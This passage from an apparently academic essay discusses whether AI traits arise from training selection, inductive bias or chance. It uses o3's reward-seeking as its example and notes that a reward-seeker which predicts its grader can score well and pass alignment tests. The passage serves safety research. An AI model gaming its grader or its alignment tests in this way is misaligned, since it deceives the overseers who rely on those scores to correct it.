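| The developer's mistake | If the behaviour is harmful | If the behaviour is welcome |
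|---|---|---|
| Assumes luck when the recipe causes it | The next model probably has it too | Some effort to preserve it was unnecessary |
| Assumes the recipe causes it when it was luck | Changes to the recipe were unnecessary | The next model may lack it |

When a behaviour is harmful, wrongly attributing it to chance is usually a worse mistake than wrongly blaming the training recipe. Suppose releasing another model with the same fault would be 20 times as bad as changing the reward, and that the change would work. Changing the reward is then worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the recipe causes the fault. A developer can therefore have good reason to act on an explanation that is too unlikely to believe.

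For welcome behaviour, wrongly assuming that it will recur is worse than wrongly assuming that it won't. A cautious developer might therefore plan for bad traits to recur and good ones to disappear, even when the same training recipe produced both. This is a sensible policy, but developers can't use it to decide what caused either trait.

A harmful goal is also dangerous wherever it came from. Every copy of a released model has the same weights, so an accident in one training run can affect all its users. Further training may not remove the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly predicts what its grader wants will get high scores, which leaves training with nothing to correct. It may also do well on alignment tests for the same reason. If developers learned that a model's reward-seeking arose by chance, they would know something more about the next model,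 but the current one would be no safer.

Biderman and colleagues use the term safety pragmatism for the related view that developers should reduce harm now instead of waiting to understand its causes. They accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but blame them for many recurring failures. If a fix suppresses a behaviour without changing what produces it, the next model may need the same fix.

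### Presuming none of the three

The alternative is to consider selection, inductive bias and chance as explanations each time, without treating any of them as the default. This follows Lloyd's advice to ask which factors produced a trait, and Sober's method of comparing how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence.

Selection is a plausible explanation for o3's reward-seeking, because a mechanism exists by which varied training would favour it and because rewarding cheating strengthened it in another model. Inductive bias may explain why o3 learned to track its grader rather than pursue another goal that would have earned as much reward. Chance may have affected how early or how strongly the tendency appeared, but we can't tell how much from one run. Separating these explanations shows which experiments are missing.

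The rule has weaknesses too. Researchers could satisfy it by mentioning all three explanations in a sentence, then carry on with their favourite. The list is also incomplete, since a result may come from a flaw in the measurement, and a trait may have helped early in training and then become useless, as the cat neurons perhaps did. When there is almost no evidence, the rule doesn't help people decide what to believe, so they will still rely on how plausible each explanation seemed beforehand, and they will disagree about that.

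Listing the possible explanations is still a better rule than presuming chance. Both rules require the same replicate runs, but under this one a shortage of runs doesn't count as support for any explanation, and inductive bias remains a possible explanation even after the runs agree. To prevent the list from becoming a formality, researchers could state in advance what share of runs should learn the goal under each explanation, and how that share should change with the reward.

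Developers who can train a large model only once can still test such predictions by training many small models and seeing whether the share that seeks reward changes steadily with size. Biderman and colleagues note that companies already use small training runs to forecast a large model's loss, and want to extend this to other properties, including those that matter for safety. Developers can also repeat only post-training, which is cheaper but leaves out the effects of luck in pretraining. Højmark and colleagues report that leading companies are greatly expanding reinforcement learning, so repeating post-training will become more expensive too.
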